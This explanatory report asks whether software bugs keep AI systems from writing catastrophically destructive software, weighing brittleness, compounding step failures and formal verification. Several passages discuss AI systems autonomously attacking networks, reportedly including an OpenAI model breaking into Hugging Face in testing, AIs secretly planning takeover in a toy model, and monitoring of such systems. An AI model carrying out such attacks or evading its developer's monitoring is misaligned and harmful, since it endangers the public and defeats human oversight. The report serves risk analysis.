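# Do software bugs limit the ability of AI systems to write catastrophically destructive software?

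## Bugs, destructive software and catastrophic damage

A software bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from what its author intended. Large programs have many bugs. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram says his company's quality team has handled more than half a million over four decades, most of them now fixed. Destructive software is software meant to damage data, computers or the machines that computers control. People who write it make the same mistakes as other programmers, and so do AI systems that write code. Some people conclude that AI systems are unlikely to write software capable of catastrophic damage soon, because large programs are full of errors and neither testing nor mathematical proof removes them all. Others reply that machine-checked proofs or better programming languages could solve this problem. A third group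 doubts that bugs are an obstacle, since destructive software may not need to be reliable.

### Three kinds of bug

Suppose a gardener writes a small program to control the twelve windows of her greenhouse. She writes down that it should open every window when the temperature inside is above 25 degrees.

Suppose a programmer writes code to open twelve windows but miscounts, so the program stops after the eleventh. She knows what the program should do but types something else. Wolfram says that bugs very often come from "simple human foibles" such as counting one too few or overlooking that one part of a program depends on another. He adds that current AI systems are typically quite good at finding bugs that follow these human patterns.

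The gardener corrects the count and installs the program, and now the windows stand open nearly all winter. She assumed the thermometer reports Celsius, but it reports Fahrenheit, and 25 degrees Fahrenheit is below freezing. Nobody could find this bug by reading the code alone, because the code is fine. The gardener was wrong about the program's environment, which includes the devices, other programs, network and people around it. Bugs like this can go unnoticed for as long as the program runs only on its author's desk.

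Once the thermometer problem is fixed, a heat wave arrives. It is 28 degrees inside and 38 outside. The program opens all twelve windows, exactly as she asked, and lets the hotter air in. The error is in her specification, the precise statement of what the program must do, which did not account for the outside temperature.

Wolfram argues that we can only tell whether a program has a bug by comparing it with a specification of what it is supposed to do, because a program compared only with itself cannot be wrong. By that definition, the greenhouse program has no bug during the heat wave, though it plainly has one if we go by the author's intention. The two definitions give the same answer for most everyday faults, but different answers when somebody claims to have proved that a program is free of bugs.

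### Testing, proof and safer languages

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. It takes little effort and finds many mistakes quickly, but a passed test covers only the case that was tried. Wolfram describes a very simple abstract machine that seems to add 1 to any number it is given. It is right for every number up to 62 but returns 72 when given 63, so testing every number from 0 to 50 would not reveal the fault.

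Programmers also test with random inputs, which are less likely to reveal rarer bugs. Wolfram sees no limit to how rare a bug can be. He reports that in his own experiments with simple rules, an exception has sometimes appeared only after billions or trillions of cases. He found the adding machine by searching through about 4 billion machines of the same size, and no one wrote it for a purpose. It therefore proves that exceptions can appear late, but it is poor evidence of how common they are in ordinary software.

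Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it. However, Wolfram notes that bugs can also arise when people translate what they mean into a formal statement. A proof attempt would have exposed the gardener's missing twelfth window. It would have exposed the Fahrenheit mistake only if someone had described the thermometer correctly in the specification, and the heat-wave program would have passed.

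A memory-safe language removes one large class of errors. In older languages such as C, a mistake can make a program read or overwrite a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't access, and attackers have long used such errors to take over machines. In a memory-safe language, such as the safe part of Rust, either the software that translates the code rejects the mistake or the program stops when the error occurs. Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of errors. All three of the gardener's faults would remain after a rewrite in Rust, because none of them involves memory.

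### What destructive software has to do

The simplest kind of destructive software is the wiper, malware that destroys data beyond recovery. Other kinds interfere with machinery that a computer controls. Destructive software of either sort generally has to do four things. It has to get in, perhaps through a vulnerability (a bug in the target's software that an attacker can use), a stolen password, or the help of someone the attacker has deceived. It has to spread to other machines, or persist on the ones it has reached until the attack begins. It has to stay under its author's direction, either by receiving commands or by following built-in rules about where and when to act. And it has to cause the harm. Some attacks can skip a step. For example, an attacker who already controls a whole network has little need for software that spreads by itself.

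An attacker gets in through bugs in the target's software, but bugs in the attacker's own software can break any of the later steps. They can also make the software do more damage than its author wanted, which is still a bug by the definition above.

Attackers have to worry about wrong beliefs about the environment because they seldom have an accurate copy of the target to practise on. If a failed attempt also warns the defenders and they close the way in, the attack becomes a one-shot task, meaning one that cannot be rehearsed realistically or retried after failure. The three camps disagree, among other things, about how many attacks are like this.

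### A finished program and an agent that repairs its code

A program that runs on its own after release keeps every bug it had when it was released. On a computer its author did not foresee, it may behave in ways the author did not plan. Some authors build in a way to send corrections later, which helps as long as the correction channel works and defenders do not block it.

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps and sees the results. An agent running an attack can write code, try it on the real target, read the error message and rewrite the code. A miscounted loop might delay it by a minute. A wrong belief about the environment could make a program running alone fail permanently, but it may delay an agent only a little longer than the loop would, since the agent can inspect the machine and correct the belief.

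The number of bugs an agent writes matters less than the number it notices in time. Some bugs produce no error message. Others give the agent no chance to try again, because they set off an alarm or destroy the machine it was working from. A wrong specification is even harder to notice, because everything appears to the agent to be going well.

How well current systems make this sort of repair is an empirical question. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things that general-purpose AI systems still struggled with. The report came out in February 2026, and the field changes so quickly that this finding may be out of date after eight months.

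To repair its software during an attack, an agent needs contact with the target and a large AI model running somewhere for as long as the attack lasts. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer has a chance to watch it and stop it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires roughly 20% extra computing. Such monitoring cannot cover a finished program once it is running on other people's machines.

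An agent could also combine the two by writing a program, trying it on test machines, fixing it and only then releasing it to run alone. This testing should remove most of the slips, but it would correct far fewer wrong beliefs, because the test machines would be set up according to the same beliefs.

### How much damage is catastrophic

Two published thresholds give the word "catastrophic" a number, and they lie far apart.

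The higher one comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined "catastrophic risk" by the same amount of economic damage, or by severe harm to or the death of "many individuals", without giving a number.

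California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that applies to developers of the largest AI models, sets a much lower threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

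| | People killed or badly injured | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion of property damage or loss |

If we read "thousands" as at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times higher for the number of people and 200 times higher for the amount of money. The dollar amounts also measure different things. Economic damage would normally include business lost while firms' computers are down, and it is less clear that property damage does.

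The gap between the two thresholds is so wide that an attack can be catastrophic under California's definition and fall far short of OpenAI's. In the rest of this report, "catastrophic damage" means harm that meets OpenAI's threshold. That seems closer to what people have in mind when they argue about AI and catastrophe, since a single large company could lose a billion dollars, California's threshold, in one bad attack. Events that meet only California's threshold are also worth knowing about, but they are a separate finding.

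OpenAI may not keep its number. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models are "approaching or reaching" its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Those critical thresholds are defined by what a model can do, not by the amount of damage. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention. It also counts if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach this level. Its explanation refers to finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them, given the right tools and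 access. Of the steps above, this mostly covers getting in. The announcement does not establish whether software written by the same model would go on to spread, stay under control and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Who directs the attack, and when

The Californian definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who closely supervised an AI system while it wrote and released a wiper could therefore do $5 billion of damage without coming under that clause. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, however, expert-level help to a person is enough.

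The effect of bugs depends partly on whether people direct an AI system or it acts on its own. People can make up for a system's weaknesses by buying equipment to test on, noticing that something looks odd, or calling off an attack and trying again later. A system acting on its own has to do all of this itself or go without. Bengio and colleagues classify the first case as malicious use and the second as a malfunction. OpenAI's framework has a category called "Long-range Autonomy" for a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. This is no longer purely hypothetical. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. A system acting on its own is also the author of its programs, so a bug is anything that makes them depart from the goal the system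 is pursuing, even if its developers wanted something else.

People who say that bugs stand in the way may mean only in the near term, which here means up to 2030, or permanently. To support the near-term claim, it is enough to show that AI systems make too many mistakes now and are not improving fast enough. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its recent pace, or speeds up dramatically.

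A claim that bugs will always keep AI systems from writing catastrophically destructive software needs a reason that holds however skilled those systems become. Wolfram offers a possible one. He argues that any program worth running does something its author could not fully foresee, and that in general the only way to find out what such a program will do is to run it. That would hold for every author, human or machine. But Wolfram allows that particular properties of a program can still be predictable, and his argument applies equally to the software that runs banks and telephone networks, which works well enough on most days. The argument is a reason to expect that some bugs will always be possible, but it does not establish whether those bugs would stop an attack.

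## The case that bugs stand in the way

The sceptical argument has no standard version. Its parts come from writings up to forty years old, and two of the three people who supplied most of them wrote before AI systems could produce useful programs. Put together as strongly as possible, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Software capable of catastrophic damage must be complex, and it must work in conditions that its author cannot rehearse.
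2. AI systems now write such software with serious faults.
3. Those faults usually make an attack fail, and seldom make it do more harm.
4. Neither testing nor verification will remove the faults soon.

If all four are true, AI systems are unlikely to write software capable of catastrophic damage in the near term, up to 2030.

The conclusion depends on every premise. Without premise 1, an attacker could write a short program, or practise until the attack worked. Without premise 3, a badly written attack might be more dangerous than a well-written one. Without premise 4, bugs might stop being an obstacle as AI systems improve. An attack "fails" here if the harm stays below the catastrophic threshold, so an attack meant to cause $300 billion of damage fails if it causes $20 billion.

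### Brittle software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, wrote *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) to dispute a belief among his colleagues that computers were improving so fast that they would soon overwhelm human beings, perhaps around 2020. He accepted that hardware was getting exponentially faster but denied that software was keeping up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same job, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and partly because doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work.

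His main complaint was what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." A shelf with one loose screw sags a little, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all. The software engineer David Parnas had given a technical reason fifteen years earlier, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Engineers who build bridges or amplifiers mostly deal with quantities that vary smoothly, so a small change in the input makes a small change in the result, and tests at a few points reveal a lot about the points between. A program jumps between separate states, far too many to test them all, and its behaviour in one state is no guide to its behaviour in the next.

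Brittleness gives some support to premise 3. If faulty software tends to stop, then a weapon made of software should tend to stop too. But this argument applies only to faults that halt a program, and many do not. The greenhouse program that mistook Fahrenheit for Celsius, for example, ran all winter without an error message and froze the plants.

In a joke that people still repeat, Lanier also wrote that a Windows crash will probably save us just as superintelligent robots are about to consume humanity, and that the poor robots will linger and beg us to reboot them. The joke is about the software the robots run on, not the software they write for other people's computers. That software can fail while the AI system that wrote it runs perfectly, or work while that system is down.

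Though he was joking, he was also seriously asking whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because the difficulty is part of software itself. He called this the most important question about the future of mankind if scenarios of machine takeover have any credibility at all. If people are the problem, a better programmer solves it, and premise 4 becomes weaker with each new generation of AI. But premise 4 could hold for a very long time if the difficulty is intrinsic.

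Lanier leaned towards the second answer but did not claim to settle the question. Programmers work under time pressure, so each one picks shortcuts that make the next one's work harder, and he thought many such failings might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code". He added an analogy from biology. Germs adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and in every example he knew of, a layer of a system that could change fast could not change very much. He offered this only as metaphorical support, which seems right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the essay's targets, published a rebuttal.

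Parts of Lanier's essay are out of date. He described artificial intelligence as a belief system that kept producing poorly designed software under new names, and he saw no sign that people could write a program that could write its own successors. AI systems now write a good deal of ordinary software. His point about brittleness does not depend on his doubts about AI, because a program can be brittle whether a person or an AI writes it.

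### Software that has to work the first time

The best source for premise 1 is Parnas, who was writing about missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan called for a system that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "star wars", was to detect missiles in flight, tell warheads from decoys and shoot them down, with software coordinating everything. Parnas sat on the panel that advised on the computing. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general. In June 1985 he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

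The system would have to recognise targets whose characteristics nobody could know in advance, because the enemy could change them on the day. It would run on a network of computers, some of which the enemy might already have destroyed. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and the war would end too quickly for anyone to correct the program.

Parnas then explained that even a minor change to a military aircraft's software needs extensive tests on the ground and then in flight. Bugs still turn up in battle, and people fix them on the spot. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. He wrote that "it is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable", and added that no large system had ever gone into service without extensive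 realistic testing.

This also answers an objection to Wolfram's argument, that banks and telephone networks work on most days even though programs are supposed to be so unpredictable. Parnas answers that programming is "a trial and error craft". Companies release software when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the management, and users then find more. A weapon for a single battle does not get the years of trial and error that a bank's software has had.

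Some of Parnas's conditions closely match those facing destructive software. Attackers also seldom have an accurate copy of the target to practise on, and defenders may disconnect machines once they notice the attack. Two other conditions, size and strict deadlines, match less well. Parnas was discussing what he expected to be the most massive software project ever attempted, with deadlines set by missiles in flight, and nothing in his essays implies that an attack on computers must be anywhere near that size. The word "complex" in premise 1 therefore needs separate evidence.

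The lack of time for repairs is the other point where the comparison is weak. Some attacks take months, which gives a human author plenty of time to send corrections. Parnas also pictured a person flying in by helicopter to make repairs, whereas an agent that repairs its own code might manage many corrections even in a short war.

Parnas argued that the missile shield's software could never be trusted, writing that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He did not predict that the shield would fail in use. In the abstract of his conference paper *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he concluded that a country with such a shield could not safely give up its own missiles, since only real use could verify the software. Mark Halpern (2005), writing in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, granted that almost all commercial software is buggy,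 often after years of use, but rejected the view that software problems make missile defence impossible.

Attackers with a lot to lose, such as a government that expects retaliation or an AI system that expects its developer to delete it after a failed attempt, have good reason not to start an attack with software they cannot rely on. An extortionist in a country that will never extradite him can release the same software at little risk to himself, and if he can try repeatedly, he needs even less confidence in each attempt. So Parnas's argument implies that attackers will hold back mainly when they have a lot to lose.

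### What Parnas thought of the remedies

Premise 4 is that neither testing nor verification will remove the faults soon. Parnas reviewed the remedies of his day and expected none of them to solve the problem for missile defence within twenty years. That period ended in 2005, so each of his reasons needs re-examining.

He had tried better engineering methods himself. In 1977 the US Navy asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs according to the best academic principles, so that people could compare the two versions. He expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on eight years later. The methods "reduce, but do not eliminate, errors". The project also didn't give him the impression that programmers lacked a good language, and he expected new languages to bring only small gains.

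The AI he distrusted consisted of rules taken from human experts. The experts described their own rules inconsistently and incompletely, so programmers kept adding a rule whenever they found a case the program could not handle, and ended up with a program nobody understood. Most of that criticism no longer applies because present-day AI systems learn from data instead, although their developers also find it hard to predict when they will fail.

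He was also sceptical of "automatic programming", in which a person writes a specification and a computer finds the program. He did not expect it to become practical for real-time systems such as missile defence. AI systems that turn a paragraph of English into a working program have since made at least the general idea practical. His second objection has held up better. People make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, and nobody had the information to write a reliable specification for missile defence.

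He raised the same difficulty against formal verification. A proof, he wrote, would mean little unless the specification described the real conditions, and the specification "might be wrong or incomplete". The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks, and he knew of no technique for proving that a program would work after unknown hardware failures. Better tools can raise the 1985 limit on size, but an author who uses them still has to find out how the enemy's decoys behave.

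The strongest remaining support for premise 4 is therefore that an attacker may lack information about the target. To prove that its attack will work, an AI system has to describe how the target's network behaves, including machines it has not seen and what the staff will do when they notice the attack. If the description is wrong, even a flawless proof won't show that the attack will work on the real network. How much this matters depends on how much the attacker can find out beforehand and how much knowledge the attack requires. Erasing every disk a program can reach, for example, requires less knowledge than damaging turbines.

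### Thirty steps in a row

An attack can require many steps in a row to succeed. If it has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, then the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 30 steps, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 55% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 21%.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
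|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 30 steps without a failure, the system could fail at only about one step in every 285. A sceptic can therefore be impressed by how well AI systems write code and still expect a long attack to fail.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so success or failure at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. It also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. The result depends heavily on both assumptions.

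An agent that fails at 5% of its steps has a 21% chance of completing a 30-step task. If it notices and repairs four out of five of those failures, only 1% of steps end in an unrepaired failure, and its chance rises to 74%.

Whether the steps are independent is harder to judge. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99% of steps on the easy half of targets and 91% on the hard half. It still averages 95% a step, but it completes all 30 steps on 74% of the easy targets and 6% of the hard ones. That is 40% overall, almost twice what the simple formula gives.

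In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tested the formula against results from real agents, collected by METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI systems. He found that a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human fitted METR's 170 tasks roughly as well as the curve METR had used. This version of the formula uses minutes instead of steps, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of its one-day tasks would finish a quarter of its two-day tasks.

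Ord's version suggests that high reliability is very hard to achieve. The tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time would be about 1/70 as long as those it completes half the time, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of 70 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about one hour. METR estimated at the time that the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, Ord estimated, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Faster doubling would shorten the delay in proportion.

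*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a more controlled experiment, came to a similar result. It compared three shapes of decline using 10,664 recorded attempts at tasks of varying length. The formula's steady multiplication fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The remaining cases showed a threshold or cliff, where strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. In those cases, the formula underestimates the chance of success for an attacker whose task is shorter than the critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

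Ord has since changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task continues rather than staying constant. For a given 50% time horizon, a falling rate makes an attacker more likely to succeed on tasks longer than the horizon and less likely to succeed on shorter ones. A common formula gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*h*)^κ, where *h* is the 50% time horizon and κ is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Published fits put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If κ is 0.7 rather than 1, the chance of success on a task four times as long as the horizon rises from 6% to 16%, but the longest task that the agent completes 99% of the time shrinks from 1/70 of the horizon to about 1/420.

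Even this revision may be wrong. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate. Running the same task several times reveals more. If failures were random slips, an agent would often fail a task once and complete it the next time. According to an earlier analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

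Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays constant. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the estimates are evidence against a rate that falls or stays constant on average. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The calculation also requires assumptions that can't be tested with the data. An alternative explanation is that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a machine.

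The 55% and 21% are best read as illustrations of how fast small error rates add up, not as forecasts. They also support the sceptic's case less than they seem to, because few people would call catastrophe unlikely if one in five attempts at a catastrophic attack succeeded.

### Attackers who misjudge their chances

The third contributor to the sceptical case, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), focuses more on AI systems' judgment than on the code they write. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal expects at least some artificial general intelligence systems (AGI, meaning AI that can attempt any task a person can) to be badly flawed, and the flawed ones to attack first. The title refers to a video in which an online game player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.

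titotal's grounds for expecting flaws are mostly examples. Very clever people hold foolish beliefs: the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley became a creationist late in life. Chatbots explain quantum mechanics correctly and then botch a question about a falling elephant. The chatbot examples come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations out of date, and they say little about premise 2 as it stands in 2026. The general observation holds up better, that every kind of intelligence we know of acts foolishly some of the time.

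titotal then describes a toy model and warns readers not to take it as a prediction. In it, a thousand AI systems are secretly planning to take over the world. Each would need ten years of preparation for, say, an 80% chance of winning, but none knows this, so each guesses how long it needs. The guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each system attacks once it has prepared for as long as it guessed.

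On average, these systems judge their prospects correctly. But the first attack comes from the system with the lowest guess, and the lowest of a thousand guesses is far below the average. That attack is most likely to come at about 3.8 years, long before the attacker is ready.

With ten systems, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years and is still almost never properly prepared. With three, there is a reasonable chance that none of them attacks too early, which titotal describes as about equal to the chance of an attack four or more years too early. A direct calculation from the stated numbers gives the attackers slightly better odds. All three guess ten years or more in one case out of eight, and at least one guesses six years or less in about 7% of cases.

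If a thousand copies of one model think alike, they will all make the same guess, so they count as one attacker. titotal reasonably counts successive versions of a model as different systems, but a few companies releasing a few versions each would produce dozens of separate guesses, not a thousand. Those guesses would also share errors, because the companies train their models on much the same text. Here too, the result depends on the assumption of independence.

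titotal tried other arrangements. In one, companies release AI systems over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one as the models improve, and the guesses become more accurate. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the first attack typically came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. In another, the releases stretch over fifty years, and the early systems need a hundred years of preparation. There the accurate later systems win, because even a wildly overconfident early system is still preparing when they arrive. When titotal cut the hundred years to seventy, the first attack was premature again. A sudden leap in capability, which titotal thinks very unlikely, would also defeat the model.

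The same selection can apply to people. titotal imagines two groups that want to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. Each runs a test with ambiguous results. One group concludes that the system needs years more work, and the other concludes that it is ready. The second group attacks and fails, which alerts the government, and the government builds defences that ruin the first group's plan.

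Together with Parnas, this gives premise 3 its best support so far. Attackers who realise that nobody can trust their software wait, so the attacks that happen would come disproportionately from those with the worst judgment, and perhaps the worst software.

But titotal's attackers fail to take over the world, which is far harder than causing catastrophic damage. In the imagined history that accompanies the model, an AI system meant to make perfume releases a virus that does not work as intended but still kills several thousand people, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. titotal warns fellow sceptics about this risk, and adds examples of disasters with no hostile intent, such as a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for soldiers. The post therefore supports the view that early attempts at world takeover would fail, but on premise 3, with the threshold at thousands of deaths, it supports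 the other side nearly as much.

### Buggy safeguards and clumsy mistakes

An old reply to the sceptics is that a developer whose software is too buggy for its AI system to carry out an attack is also unlikely to get the safety part right. People have to build whatever is supposed to keep the system from trying to attack, or to stop it if it tries. Bugs would then make a dangerous AI system more likely, even as they made its attacks less effective.

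Parnas's argument strengthens this reply. Nobody can fully test a safeguard against a powerful and hostile AI system before such a system exists, so the safeguard has to work the first time. The developer will also tend to fix the wrong bugs first, because customers complain when an AI system writes programs that crash, but nobody complains about a flaw that would matter only when the system had a real chance to seize power.

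The reply does not refute any of the four premises. If it is right, attempts are more likely, but each one is no more likely to succeed. It also does not apply to a criminal who deliberately uses an AI system to write a wiper, because that attack does not require the AI system to have gone wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, raise a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI capable of wiping out humanity would not make "clumsy mistakes" that gave people a last chance to switch it off. They expect any early disaster to come from "a much dumber AI".

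Yudkowsky and Soares agree with titotal on that last point but disagree about what happens next. titotal expects a series of bungled attacks to frighten governments into strict controls or a ban before any AI system is good enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would draw the right lesson. They suggest that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, AI companies might say the real danger was bad people and ask for permission to hurry ahead with a defensive AI. They point out that research on making viruses more dangerous largely continued after COVID, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

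Their remark about clumsy mistakes is partly true by definition, since an AI able to defeat humanity must be able to succeed despite its mistakes. It is also a claim about skill, which removes some bugs more easily than others. A superintelligent AI would presumably not miscount the windows of a greenhouse. It could still be wrong about a network it had never seen, though it might be clever enough to inspect the network first or to choose a plan that didn't depend on the details. The objection affects the near-term conclusion only if such an AI exists by 2030. Until then, any destructive software AI might write would come from the "much dumber" systems, which on this view make clumsy mistakes but can still cause disasters.

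## The case that proofs and better languages could remove the obstacle

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because the difficulty is inherent in software. Some programmers and computer scientists answer that most bugs survive because removing them costs more than it is worth. If they are right, premise 4 of the sceptical case, that neither testing nor verification will remove the faults soon, depends on the cost of removing them, which AI could quickly reduce. These writers are discussing ordinary software, such as compression programs and aircraft controls, so applying their reasoning to destructive software needs a separate argument.

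### Kurzweil's reply to Lanier

Lanier had called it "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied with two counterexamples, software that lands aeroplanes and software that monitors patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and noted that humans had caused some.

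The examples refute the claim that complex software always breaks. They are less effective against Parnas's argument, because he accepted that software becomes reliable through repeated correction under realistic conditions. Engineers can correct landing software this way because they can measure a runway beforehand and aeroplanes land every day, but they may not be able to do the same with software for a single attack.

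Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means judging a field's future by the difficulty of one's current work. He gave the example of biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so a plan to finish the rest in 15 years seemed hopeless to them. He argued that software was improving too. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words, and in 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors. At that rate, productivity grows about eighteenfold in 25 years.

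But productivity measures how much software a team produces, not how much of it is correct. A team that writes eighteen times as much code with the same number of faults per page writes eighteen times as many faults.

Kurzweil also expected methods such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to data, to make systems more complex without making them more brittle. That prediction has held up well, and the AI systems that now write code are neural networks. But the code they write is still conventional and just as brittle.

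### Bugs as an expense

*Why software has bugs*, an undated essay from a time when a processor had around a billion transistors, gives the simplest version of the economic argument. It argues that writing a program without bugs is possible but expensive, and that for most programs the extra time and money would bring the maker no advantage. Its main example is the processor, which is usually free of bugs because chip companies spend vast amounts on formal verification.

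Some organizations have good reason to pay for extra care to prevent bugs. Leo de Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a single hardware bug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Hypothesis' *The Economics of Software Correctness* gives the similar example of NASA, which can lose billions of dollars, years of work and many lives to one bug. Most customers will not pay for that level of care.

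The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. For example, if the bugs in a shop's ordering program will cost its developer $50,000 over the program's lifetime, and proving the program correct would cost $2 million, the developer will leave the bugs in. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to $20,000, the proof costs less than the bugs, and the developer will pay for it.

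Kleppmann expects AI to make this kind of cut in the cost of verification, because most of that cost is skilled labour. Verifying the 8,700 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. In December 2025 he wrote that AI systems were getting "pretty good" at writing proofs but still needed expert guidance. He found it easy to imagine full automation within a few years.

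Later events support him on the labour. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI company Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. However, the theorem can be stated in one line that mathematicians agreed on centuries ago, while a precise account of what a program should do may run to many pages that nobody has written yet.

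### How an unreliable author can produce a reliable program

AI systems make mistakes in proofs as well as in programs. Kleppmann argues that this hardly matters, because a proof assistant rejects every invalid proof and makes the AI system try again. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person, perhaps with an AI system's help, writes a specification.
2. An AI model writes a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.
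3. The kernel of the proof assistant, a few thousand lines of code, checks every step of the proof and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model receives an error message and goes back to step 2.

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its output should be in ascending order, and it should contain each number exactly as often as the input does. If *x* is the input list and *y* is the output list, with *m* numbers *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₘ, the specification is:

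- *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *m* − 1
- count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*) for every number *v*

Here count(*v*, *y*) is the number of times *v* occurs in *y*.

A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the model proposes a program that sorts numbers by starting with an empty list and inserting them one at a time, each in its proper place. The empty list is in order. If every insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number, the final list is in order and contains exactly the input numbers, however many there are.

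Suppose the model's first version has a bug that discards any number already in the list. To prove the second requirement, the model has to cover three cases: the new number is smaller than, larger than, or equal to the number beside it. In the third case, it would have to prove that adding nothing raises a count by one, which is impossible, and the error message identifies this case as unproved. The model changes the program to keep duplicates and writes a new proof, which the kernel accepts. Random tests could easily have missed this bug, because only about one in 100,000 lists of five numbers drawn at random from a million contains a repeat.

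De Moura, who leads the development of Lean, thinks detailed feedback matters a great deal. Lean shows the model what remains to be proved, which facts it may use and what changed after each step, while a tool that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives it no information about how to proceed.

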